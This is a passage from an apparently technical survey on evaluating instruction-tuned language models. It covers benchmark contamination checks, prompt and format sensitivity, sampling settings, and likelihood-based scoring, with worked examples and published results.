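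Suitable training can improve performance on new constraints. Starting from an intermediate version of Tülu 3 8B, Pyatkin and colleagues trained on IFEval's constraints and the 29 new ones together, often with several in one prompt. IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and IFBench from 25.5 to 44.6. They had designed the training constraints to cover skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying, which IFBench also tests, so the IFBench gain is evidence about new tasks of a trained type. But the score on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares whole answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, and some outputs met the constraints while ignoring the request. For example, one answer to a question about flower prices only repeated the required keywords.

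IFBench is no longer held out for anyone who picks a training recipe because it did well in these experiments, since that choice uses IFBench for development. Its coverage is also limited. *LIFT* (2026) classes IFBench's constraints as global and introduces a benchmark with constraints on content and constraints that apply to only part of an answer. A model could improve on IFBench without getting better at following either kind.

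### Searching the training data for test questions

A benchmark that nobody consulted can still leak into the training data. Lambert and colleagues checked for such contamination by looking for runs of eight consecutive tokens (8-grams) shared by test and training prompts. They compared only prompts because developers often regenerate the answers. They counted a test prompt and a training prompt as overlapping if more than half of the test prompt's tokens lay in runs shared with that training prompt.

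Here is the rule at work on three invented questions, counting words in place of tokens and ignoring punctuation.

- **Test question:** A baker makes 24 rolls each morning and sells most of them to the café next door. If 9 rolls are left, how many did she sell?
- **Training question A:** A baker makes 30 rolls each morning and sells most of them to the café next door. If 12 rolls are left, how many did she sell?
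- **Training question B:** Each day a bakery produces 24 bread rolls. The café beside it buys all but 9. How many rolls does the café buy?

The test question has 27 words. It shares with question A a run of 14 words, from "rolls each morning" to "If", and a run of eight at the end. The opening "A baker makes" also matches but is too short to count. In total, 22 of the 27 words match, or 81%, so the rule flags question A, even though its numbers are different and its answer is 18 instead of 15. Question B is a paraphrase with the same numbers and answer as the test question, but the rule misses it because the two share no run of eight words, which gives a score of 0%.

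Papers need to state the rule exactly. Question A contains 8 of the test question's 20 different eight-word runs, or 40%. A team that applied the 50% threshold to runs would have kept question A, while a team that applied it to words would have removed it, and both teams could report "8-gram overlap with a 50% threshold".

Lambert and colleagues also set a threshold for whole training sets, treating a set as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the examples in any benchmark. They dropped every set that was contaminated with an unseen benchmark. For development benchmarks, they dropped the whole set if the model did about as well without it, and otherwise removed only the matching prompts. A set below the threshold could stay unchanged, even if it contained close copies of up to 26 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions.

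Some public datasets were far above the threshold. Evol CodeAlpaca, a set of coding instructions, overlapped with 70.7% of HumanEval, and NuminaMath-TIR overlapped with 18.2% of MATH. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, overlapped with 46.5% of AlpacaEval, 10.3% of MMLU and 8.9% of GSM8K, probably because people paste benchmark questions into chatbots. The team left out LMSYS-Chat-1M and used cleaned versions of the other two. Several rounds of cleaning slightly lowered the development scores.

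They also tried comparing embeddings, numerical representations of meaning that could in principle catch question B, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a question on a similar subject. More recent work combines methods. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning.

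The Tülu 3 check covered the team's own training prompts but not the data behind the Llama base model, where contamination can also matter. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* tested this with small models, of up to 344 million parameters, trained on web text that contained varying numbers of copies of the MATH test set. One copy pushed the models' prediction error below the estimated minimum for clean text. The study also found that later tuning on MATH's training questions could raise or lower the test score, depending on how many copies the model had seen. Long solutions were much harder to memorise than short ones, so a benchmark with one-word answers may be more exposed than MATH.

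Outsiders usually can't run any of these checks. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, point out that most models have no public overlap statistics and that third parties can't access the training data. Researchers may also contaminate a closed model by testing it. Balloccu and colleagues found that 90 of the 212 papers they reviewed had used the ChatGPT website rather than the API. OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what users typed into the website, but not on what they sent through the API. In those 90 papers, researchers had entered about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets, some with the correct answers. The total is rough because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that a paper had used the whole dataset if it named no split or sample. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of these examples the company trained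 on.

### What a held-out gain proves

Even if a team avoids all of these problems, a higher score on a new type of task may not mean that the model has learned to follow instructions. Kung and Peng found that much of such a gain can come from something simpler. They tuned a 770-million-parameter model on Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on the held-out types. In one version, they kept only the list of allowed labels in the instructions for classification tasks, and deleted the definition entirely for other tasks. The model did almost as well as one tuned on the full definitions. In another version, they kept the correct answers to the training questions but gave the solved example in each prompt a wrong answer in the right form. With up to 50 training questions per task, this too made almost no difference, and at 200 the model tuned with correct solved examples was only slightly better.

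A baseline that picks one of the allowed labels at random scored 42.6% on the classification tasks. The untuned model scored about 13%, mostly because only 27% of its answers were allowed labels. Tuning on a single example per task raised that share to 97% and the score to 43%. The tuned model therefore did no better than guessing, though its 30-point gain looks like generalisation to new tasks. With 200 examples per task it reached 52%, about nine points above guessing.

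Format can also distort comparisons between models. T0 scored 34.0% on the same classification tasks, worse than guessing and ten points below the model tuned by Kung and Peng. When they restricted both models to the allowed labels, T0 scored 51.3% and the other model 47.1%.

These results don't show that tuned models ignore instructions in general. Kung and Peng tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and none trained on human preferences. Alpaca, which they tested without further tuning, lost almost ten points on tasks that require written answers when they cut down the definitions, so it was evidently using them. Wei and colleagues trained a far larger model on bare inputs or dataset names in place of instructions, and it scored much lower on held-out clusters. They also found that tuning helped their two largest models on held-out tasks but hurt those with 8 billion parameters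 or fewer, so a finding about held-out tasks at one size may not apply at another.

A model can also learn the form of a test from data that contain none of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. They don't consider it cheating, but they show that it confuses comparisons. They evaluated 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted this equation to each benchmark:

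accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computation used in the original training, and c is the level of log C at which scores start to rise above chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. θ fell to about half a point on each benchmark and was not statistically significant.

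Even after so much tuning, accuracy rose with computation as closely as before, so the tuning had removed the difference between old and new models but not the difference between small and large ones. The researchers also used ARC and HellaSwag to check whether the newer models had memorised test questions. Newer models had no advantage when the software scored each answer option separately, but they had a large advantage on the same questions when the prompt listed the options with letters, as in MMLU. Practice with lettered options would explain this change, whereas memorising the questions would not.

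A clean split therefore shows only that a gain on a held-out benchmark didn't come from memorised answers. To rule out guessing in the right format, a paper also needs a random baseline and a score for the untuned model with its output restricted to allowed answers. To credit one tuning method over another, both models need the same practice with the form of the test. If a gain survives these comparisons and also appears on an unseen benchmark, as the gain from Tülu 3's mathematics data did on DeepMind Mathematics, I think it's reasonable to say that the model has learned a skill. The claim should still name that skill, since the gain from the same project's IFEval data didn't carry over to an unseen benchmark.

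### What to write about the split

A paper should state, for each benchmark, how it relates to the training data and which decisions its scores influenced. It should name the split and, if the team used a sample, list the sampled questions. Without this, other researchers have to guess or ask. Balloccu and colleagues wrote to the teams behind seven papers that didn't give the number of examples, and two didn't reply. The paper should also give the overlap rule in enough detail for others to apply it, and say what the overlap check left out.

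All this fits in one paragraph. For the benchmarks in this section's first table, a statement for Tülu 3 8B could read:

> We trained on GSM8K's training questions and on IFEval's constraint types, so our scores on these benchmarks measure performance on new examples of trained tasks. We consulted both during development, along with HumanEval, and chose the final checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores. DeepMind Mathematics and IFEval-OOD test trained skills with new problems and constraints, and we did not look at our scores on them during development. We compared our training prompts with all test prompts and counted a test prompt as overlapping if more than half of its tokens lie in 8-token runs it shares with a single training prompt. We dropped every training set that overlapped with more than 2% of an unseen benchmark. For development benchmarks, we dropped either the whole training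 set or only the matching prompts. This check misses paraphrases and does not cover the base model's original training data. We do not know whether other developers trained on these benchmarks or consulted them.

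## Choosing and recording the prompt and generation settings

After choosing its test questions, a team has to decide what text the model receives and how the model generates its reply. The table lists these choices in the order an evaluator faces them, and the details another researcher needs to repeat the run exactly.

| Choice | What an exact rerun needs |
|---|---|
| Wording | The full instruction, and whether the same phrasing occurs in the tuning data |
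| Format | Every separator, line break, capital letter and option label |
| Solved examples | The examples themselves, in order, and whether every question gets the same ones |
| System message | Its text, or a statement that there was none |
| Chat template | The template and its version, or a statement that there was none |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | The text of the request, and any reasoning mode with its effort level |
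| Temperature and related settings | The numerical values and the random seeds |
| Maximum length | The limit in tokens, and how many answers reached it |
| Number of samples | How many answers per question, and how they combine into one score |

The items in the first six rows mostly end up in a single string of text, so the simplest complete record is that string, exactly as the model received it, for every question. Researchers can save it if they run the model themselves, but if they use a company's API they can save only what they sent.

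### Wording

Some instruction-tuned models do better with phrasings they saw during tuning than with new ones. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, collected 319 instructions from 36 graduate students for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests. All five models did worse on average with these instructions than with phrasings from their own tuning data. The loss ranged from 2.2 points for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 to 5.6 points for the smaller of two Alpaca models.

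The losses varied by benchmark. On MMLU, four of the five models' scores changed by less than a point. Sun and colleagues think this is because all MMLU questions have the same four-option form, so the students' instructions were close to the trained ones. On BIG-bench tasks with several categories to choose from, the two Alpaca models lost 14 and 16 points. In a further test on seven datasets, the largest Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one. Researchers can therefore hold out phrasings as well as tasks, and a model tested on its training phrasings gets an easier test than its users will give it.

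New wording can also change which model looks best. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, threw out the faulty paraphrases by hand, and kept around 200 per task. They ran up to 16 instruction-tuned models with each paraphrase on 100 questions. (The whole study, with hand-written paraphrases and some OpenAI models, covers 20 models and 39 tasks.) To measure how far the prompts agreed, they used Kendall's W, which treats each prompt as a judge that ranks the models:

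W = 12 · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of prompts, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks across all prompts, and R̄ is the average of these sums. W is 1 if every prompt gives the same ranking and 0 if every model has the same rank sum. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. On one of the harder tasks, T0++ ranked first with one valid paraphrase and ninth with another.

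Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the prompt lowered the average performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% and raised that of a larger one by 46%. Some of these differences might shrink with more data, since chance alone can easily move a score on 100 questions by five points. But the choice of paraphrase made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks.

More recent reviews cite even larger gaps. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best.

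Adding the same instruction to a prompt can seem to have opposite effects in different studies. Laskar and colleagues describe two evaluations that used the same set of dialogues to summarise. A word limit in the prompt lowered the score in one and raised it in the other. Readers can't work out why without both teams' full prompts and settings.

Extreme sensitivity to wording may be a sign of contamination. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained some of their French-English models on benchmark test questions. When these questions made up more than 75% of the last training mixture, the model memorised them, and its scores collapsed if the test format differed even slightly from the one in training.

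### Format

Two prompts can contain the same words and still differ in punctuation, spacing and capitals. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats. For example, "Passage:" and "Answer:" on one line might become "PASSAGE" and "ANSWER" on separate lines. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats, kept the solved examples and their order fixed, and measured the spread (the best accuracy minus the worst).

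The median spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks it was at least 15 points for every Llama 2 model tested, and the largest spread was 76 points. These figures understate the full spread because they cover only ten formats per task. A wider search over 320 formats with GPT-3.5, which cost less than $10 per task, gave a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

A comparison that uses one format for all models can still be unfair, because a format that suits one model may not suit another. Sclar and colleagues found that when one model beat another by at least two points, a different format put the other model ahead by at least two points in about 14% of cases. In 76% of these reversals between Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B, both results were statistically significant, so small samples don't explain most of them. Sclar and colleagues therefore want papers to report a range of scores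 over plausible formats.

Their evidence has limits for instruction-tuning research. All the models except GPT-3.5 and a tuned version of Falcon-7B were base models, and the main results come from classification and multiple-choice tasks with one or five solved examples.

### Sensitive models or rigid scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, dispute the usual reading of such results. They point out that instruction tuning uses many different prompts, so it would be odd if a new one affected tuned models so much. They suspect the scoring methods are responsible. Sclar and colleagues mainly used likelihood scoring, and Mizrahi and colleagues required exact matches on the BIG-bench tasks. Exact matching gives no credit for a right answer in an unexpected form, and a new prompt can change the form without changing the answer.

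To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the results with each benchmark's conventional method and then with a model judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

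The ranking of models also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the four open models, where 1 means that both templates rank the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On MATH, the two methods gave almost the same high correlation, 0.96, because the benchmark's conventional scoring already recognises equivalent expressions. So rule-based scoring can be stable if the rules are good.

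These results are strong evidence that older studies overstated how much average scores depend on the prompt, but they don't show that the prompt hardly matters. Some of the improvement on the multiple-choice benchmarks may come from a change in the task, because with a judge the model wrote an answer instead of having its probabilities compared. Even with the judge, the correlation on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, was only 0.50.

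Hua and colleagues also had people mark 600 answers per benchmark, from one model answering 50 questions under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of questions overall, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On the remaining questions, about a quarter, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template. Random sampling wasn't the cause, because the models chose the most likely word at every step. Average accuracy stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Researchers who report only average accuracy can probably rely on this offsetting, but those who analyse individual errors can't.

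*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) measures how further training affects this sensitivity. Choi further trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on one task, judging whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used one instruction, either a short one or one with a detailed definition of relevance. Choi then tested the models with ten paraphrases that differed from both. The score, nDCG@10, measures how well a model puts relevant passages near the top of a list. The next table shows the standard deviation of this score across the ten paraphrases, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 100.

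| Model | Before training | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 |

Training cut sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. The 8B model was already steady, and neither of its changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the two training instructions had reliably different effects on it, so the wording a team trains with can affect how the model later responds to other wordings. A Gemma model of similar size showed a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant, and a Mistral model showed no difference in that direction. The training covered a single task, so the results don't show what broad instruction tuning does.

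Choi's second dataset, of product searches, is relevant to the dispute about scoring. When the 8B model wrote its answer, sensitivity seemed to rise after training, from 1.21 points to 1.41 or 1.71, depending on the training instruction. When Choi scored the same model by comparing the likelihoods of the two labels, sensitivity went from 1.36 to 1.19 or 1.38. Average accuracy was nearly the same under both methods. Unrecognised answers can't explain the difference, because 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels. But the changes are half a point or less and are reported without confidence intervals, so they are better evidence that the scoring method matters than of whether training raised or lowered sensitivity.

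Recent models are still sensitive to prompt wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) tests them with typos and rephrasings that keep the meaning. A single such change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases, and these changes accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. A ranking can change because two nearly tied models swap places, so most comparisons may still be useful. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analyses 12,000 instructions, each written in 11 styles, and finds that instructions with higher average scores also have scores that vary less with style.

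### Solved examples and the system message

Solved examples show the model what form of answer the evaluator expects, so they may make the wording of instructions matter less. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which a tuned T5 model handled reworded instructions well when given examples and much less well without them. Sclar and colleagues found that performance still varied widely between prompt formats even with five examples. The two results are compatible because the first study tested wording on a tuned model, while the second tested formatting, mostly on base models.

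The choice and order of the examples also affect the output, so Sclar and colleagues kept both fixed. Papers often don't explain how they chose their examples. Laskar and colleagues note that developers' own reports tend to show few-shot prompts beating zero-shot ones, while many independent evaluations find no such advantage on some tasks. They wonder whether the developers picked examples that worked well. Random selection with a published seed removes this suspicion, but the same seed can produce different examples if the software version or the order of the dataset changes, so it is safer to publish the examples themselves.

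With a chat model, the evaluator also has to decide where to put the examples. They can all go in one user message, or each can be an earlier exchange, with the question as the user's turn and the solution as the model's. The model receives a different string in each case, even though the wording of the examples is the same.

The system message is a block of text before the conversation that sets the model's role or general rules. None of the experiments above varied it separately, so they don't measure its effect. Some chat templates insert a default system message when the evaluator supplies none, so two teams that both report "no system message" may have run different prompts. With closed models, even a careful evaluator may not know the full prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues kept OpenAI's models out of their main experiment partly because the API reportedly added hidden instructions to users'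 prompts or sent the prompts to other models.

### The chat template

The usual advice is to evaluate a tuned model with the chat template it was trained on. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics benchmarks by comparing a mathematics prompt inside the template, the question alone inside the template, and the question with no template. Models did best with both the prompt and the template, and tuned models consistently lost accuracy when given only the question with no template. Some base models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, may do better without a template. Comparing such a base model with its tuned version under the same setting, with or without the template, therefore puts one of them at a disadvantage.

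Godey and colleagues used LM-Evaluation-Harness, but some of its tasks didn't support chat templates, so they wrote their own versions of those tasks. They then found that some tuned models scored higher on certain tasks without the template. To keep a format mismatch from hiding a model's knowledge, they ran every model on every task with and without the template and reported the higher score. They don't report how large the differences were.

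Their solution is open and treats all the models alike, but it has two problems. Readers of a table of higher scores can't see which condition produced each number, so they can't rerun a single entry without trying both. The higher of two scores also tends to be too high, just as the best of several checkpoints does, and models whose scores vary more gain more. The team had already done the runs, so it could have avoided both problems by publishing both columns.

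### Reasoning, temperature, length and samples

The record has to cover any request for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt and also the reasoning mode, which the user sets outside the prompt. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of regional knowledge in 91 languages, describes its setup carefully. It reports running Claude Opus 4.7 with greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature 0, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models at low reasoning effort with "API-default sampling". The effort level is useful to report, but "API-default" doesn't identify the sampling settings, because the company can change them and a later reader would have to find out what they were that month. A paper can give the actual values or, if the company doesn't publish them or let users set them, say so and give the date.

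Testing at temperature 0 can underestimate a model's ability on long reasoning problems, though it seems the obvious choice for a repeatable test. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters at temperatures from 0 to 1, using two competition sets, AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems), and a 500-problem sample of MATH. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. The best scores came at higher temperatures, where results also varied more from run to run. Changing top-p, which limits the model to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share, moved scores by up to 8 points. Higher top-p values generally improved scores without making them less stable.

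Above temperature 0, the random seed also matters. Over 20 seeds, a model's score varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23. Such swings are expected on small tests, since one more correct answer on AIME'24 adds 3.3 points. But reusing a seed doesn't guarantee an identical rerun. The same configuration on five computing clusters gave AIME'24 scores up to 8 points apart for one model and 6 for another, even when averaged over several seeds. An exact record therefore includes the type of processor and the versions of the software that ran the model.

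Two results from the same paper show how much repeated runs help. A small model called R1-Distill averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. DeepScaleR, which another team trained from R1-Distill, averaged 37.0% with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and each model runs once, R1-Distill will score higher about 15% of the time. If each model's score is averaged over ten runs, this will happen less than once in a thousand comparisons. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks at least ten times and reporting the mean and standard deviation. More runs reduce the effect of randomness in generation, but not the uncertainty from testing on only 30 problems.

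Published practice varies far more than this advice allows. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the AIME'24 settings that the developers of 21 reasoning models had used:

| Model | Temperature | Maximum length (tokens) | Samples per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | 0.6 | 32,768 | 64 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.7 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMO | 0 | 32,768 | 1 |
| s1.1-32B | 0 | 32,768 | 64 |
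| Oat-Zero-7B | 0 | 3,000 | 1 |
| MiniMath-R1-1.5B | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The entry for s1.1 lists temperature 0 and 64 repeats, but at temperature 0 a model should write nearly the same answer every time. Either the repeats added almost no information or one of the two numbers is wrong, and only the saved outputs could show which.

"64 samples" is also ambiguous unless the paper says how it combined them. Here the score is the average accuracy of the 64 answers, which estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Scoring only the most common answer, or counting a question as correct if any of the 64 answers is right, would give a different number.

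The maximum length is the setting most likely to distort scores unnoticed, as the 192-token limit did on GSM8K. Reasoning models need far more tokens, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lowering the limit reduced their scores, most of all on problems with long solutions. Answers that came close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. The limit didn't cause all of these errors, because long answers were more often wrong even when the model had finished them. The share of answers that reached the limit is therefore the most that a higher limit could correct. The limit can't have mattered much if that share is 1%, but a score with 20% of answers cut off can't be trusted as a measure of ability.

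A single token limit for all models isn't always possible. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave most models 32,768 tokens but gave those based on Qwen2.5-Math only 4,096, to match what the base model supports. They also advise tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. Both practices raise the question of how much an evaluator should adapt the test to the model.

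### One prompt, several prompts or the best prompt

Suppose two models, X and Y, answer the same test questions with five wordings of the instruction.

| Prompt | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 68 |
| 2 | 62 | 67 |
| 3 | 66 | 66 |
| 4 | 71 | 69 |
| 5 | 61 | 65 |
| Average | 66 | 67 |
| Best | 71 | 69 |
| Worst | 61 | 65 |

A paper would report that X leads by two points if it used only the first prompt, that Y leads by one if it averaged over all five, and that X leads by two if it gave each model its best prompt. X wins on two prompts, Y wins on two, and they tie on one, so Kendall's W is 0.

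The average isn't conclusive either. Y's lead over X on the five prompts is −2, 5, 0, −2 and 4 points, an average of one point. The differences have a standard deviation of 3.3, so the standard error of the average is 1.5. Reducing it to half a point would take about 44 prompts of the same kind. With five, it is fair to conclude that the models are about equally good on average. X's scores seem to depend more on the wording, since they range over 10 points and Y's over 4, but five prompts give only a rough estimate of this too.

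A single fixed prompt takes little compute and is easy to rerun, and if every team uses the benchmark's standard prompt, their scores are at least comparable in that respect. But one prompt isn't enough to measure how much tuning improves a model, because the gain can depend on the prompt's wording. In Choi's results, training with the short instruction raised the 1.7B model's score from 20.0 to 48.0 with one of the ten paraphrases and from 47.5 to 54.2 with another. A paper that used a single prompt could have reported a gain of 28 points or of 7, while the average gain over all ten was 15.

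Testing a model with several prompts gives a better estimate of what a user who writes an ordinary request will get, and it shows how much the wording affects the score. The extra work can be kept small. Mizrahi and colleagues found that a language model can write the paraphrases without anyone checking them by hand. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates on ARC-Challenge gave much the same variation and agreement between rankings as more than 100. A team with a fixed budget can also run each prompt on fewer questions. The average still depends on which prompts go into it, so the whole set belongs in the published record, with the score for each.

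Comparing models on their best prompts suits a company that will build one product, because it can spend a week refining its prompt and wants to know how good each model is after that. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this measure for such users, and an average or a measure of robustness for developers of general models. The choice of measure can change how models compare. On the simple language tasks, LLaMA-based models matched T5-based models when each used its best prompt, but fell behind on average across prompts.

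Choosing the best prompt is a form of tuning, so it needs development questions that don't count toward the final score, like those FLAN's developers used to choose among their instruction wordings. Every model also needs the same number of candidate prompts, because a model that gets more attempts has an advantage, and developers usually try more prompts on their own model than on a rival's.

A reasonable protocol can combine these approaches. It makes sense to set the chat template, temperature and length limit for each model. The template belongs to the model, and anyone who uses the model properly will apply it. Developers often recommend a temperature and a length limit, and most users will keep them. Wording and format vary from user to user, so it makes sense to give all the models the same dozen or so prompts and report the average and the range. The team should settle all this before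 it sees any test scores, since anyone who has seen the table above can choose the rule that favours their own model.

If the budget allows only one prompt, researchers can still state how large a gap between models they would treat as meaningful. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues found that scores varied between templates with a standard deviation of about half a point to two points when a model judged the answers, but 28 points for Gemma-2-9B under likelihood scoring. A two-point lead on one prompt, like X's, is therefore weak evidence with a model judge and no evidence with likelihood scoring.

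## Turning model output into a score

An evaluator can score a model on multiple-choice questions in two ways. One is to have the model write an answer and use a program to extract the chosen option. The other, likelihood scoring, is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

Likelihood scoring comes in two forms, and the difference between them led to the conflicting ARC-Challenge scores. Gu and colleagues illustrate them with a school science question about what makes up most of the Earth's core. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the software compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. In the cloze formulation, the prompt contains only the question. The software puts each option in turn after "Answer:" and calculates how probable its words are.

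The cloze formulation suits weak models because base models have learned to continue text. Gu and colleagues tested one base model on MMLU throughout its training. With lettered options, it scored at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, but its cloze scores were informative much earlier. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of their 15 base models scored near chance with letters and above chance without them. But the cloze formulation understates the ability of strong models. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% without. Questions with options like "none of the above" don't work in cloze form, because the model can't see the other options.

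OLMES, the evaluation standard that Gu and colleagues propose, runs both formulations and keeps the higher score. This inflates the score a little, as does keeping the higher of the scores with and without a chat template, but their results table at least marks which formulation produced each number.

Even looking up the probability of a letter requires care, because most models treat "A" at the start of a line and "A" after a space as different tokens. The letter in the list of options may therefore not be the token the model would produce after "Answer:". OLMES puts a space before each letter in the list so that the two tokens match.

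### Comparing options of different lengths

The probability of a written option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. None of these can exceed 1, so longer options tend to have lower probabilities even when they are right. Evaluators correct for this by normalising. Gu and colleagues distinguish four methods, where a is an answer option, q is the prompt with the question, and u is a prompt that contains only "Answer:".

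- No normalisation: ln P(a | q)
- Per token: ln P(a | q) / number of tokens in a
- Per character: ln P(a | q) / number of characters in a
- Relative to the answer's probability without the question: ln P(a | q) − ln P(a | u)

The last method has the name PMI, after pointwise mutual information. It measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer.

Suppose option A has a log-probability of −6 over 2 tokens and 6 characters, and option B has −8 over 4 tokens and 16 characters. The option with the higher score counts as the model's answer.

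| Normalisation | Option A | Option B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | −8 | A |
| Per token | −6 / 2 = −3 | −8 / 4 = −2 | B |
| Per character | −6 / 6 = −1 | −8 / 16 = −0.5 | B |

The model and the question are the same in all of these cases. Before normalisation, the model gives A about seven times the probability of B, but B wins under both length corrections. PMI also needs the log-probability of each answer after the bare "Answer:". If these are −9 for A and −10 for B, then A scores 3 and B scores 2, so A wins. If A is a common phrase with −7 and B a rare one with −12, then A scores 1 and B scores 4, so B wins.

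Gu and colleagues compared the four methods on ten datasets. Dividing by characters gave the highest score for all 15 models on HellaSwag, where the options are continuations of a passage. PMI did so for all 15 on OpenBookQA and for ten of the 15 on ARC-Challenge. These science datasets often have unusual phrases as answers, such as "Whirlpool bath" where a model would more likely write "Bathtub", and PMI compensates for that. OLMES therefore specifies a method for each dataset, which removes the freedom to choose. On average, this lowers scores by at most about one point compared with using the best method for each model.

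The normalisation rule has to cover small details, such as whether the space before an answer counts as a character, which it does in OLMES. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OLMES uses no normalisation because "yes" and "no" are single tokens. Dividing by the number of characters gave some models slightly higher scores there, but only because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

### LLaMA 65B's two scores on MMLU

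The best-known dispute over scoring concerns LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that its MMLU scores for LLaMA were far below those in Meta's paper. Hugging Face explained the difference in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*.

The leaderboard ran LM Evaluation Harness, a program from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. Meta had adapted code by MMLU's original developers. Hugging Face ran both implementations on the same models, along with a third from HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite. All three showed the model five solved examples and a lettered list of options, but each used different model outputs to score the answers.

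| Implementation | What it compares | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B | GPT-NeoX 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | The probabilities of the four letters | 63.6 | 55.8 | 26.2 |
| HELM | The letter the model writes and the correct letter | 63.7 | 57.1 | 25.6 |
| Harness, January 2023 | The probabilities of four full answers, each a letter plus its text | 48.8 | 52.7 | 33.3 |

The original code ignores every token except the four letters. If a model's most probable next word is "Zygote", to use Hugging Face's example, the code still marks the model correct as long as the right letter is more probable than the other three. HELM would mark it wrong. This rarely mattered in practice, and the two implementations agreed to within 2.4 points on all eight models tested, probably because the solved examples had shown the models that they should answer with a letter.

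The harness summed the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so the wording of an option could affect the score more than its letter did. Suppose a model gives the letter C a log-probability of −0.5 and B −1.5, but the text after C adds −4 and the text after B only −2. C scores higher if only the letters are compared, but B scores higher on the full answers, with −3.5 against −4.5.

The harness's prompt also left out a line naming the subject and put "Choices:" before the options. Hugging Face didn't test these changes separately, so they may account for some of the 15 points. But the prompts in HELM and the original code also differed slightly, with little effect, so most of the gap probably comes from what the harness compared.

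The harness lowered LLaMA 65B's score by 15 points but raised GPT-NeoX's from about chance (25%) to 33.3%. It also ranked Falcon 40B above LLaMA 65B, although LLaMA led by seven or eight points under the other two methods. Hugging Face points out that a team that had reproduced LLaMA perfectly would have concluded from the harness score that its training had failed.

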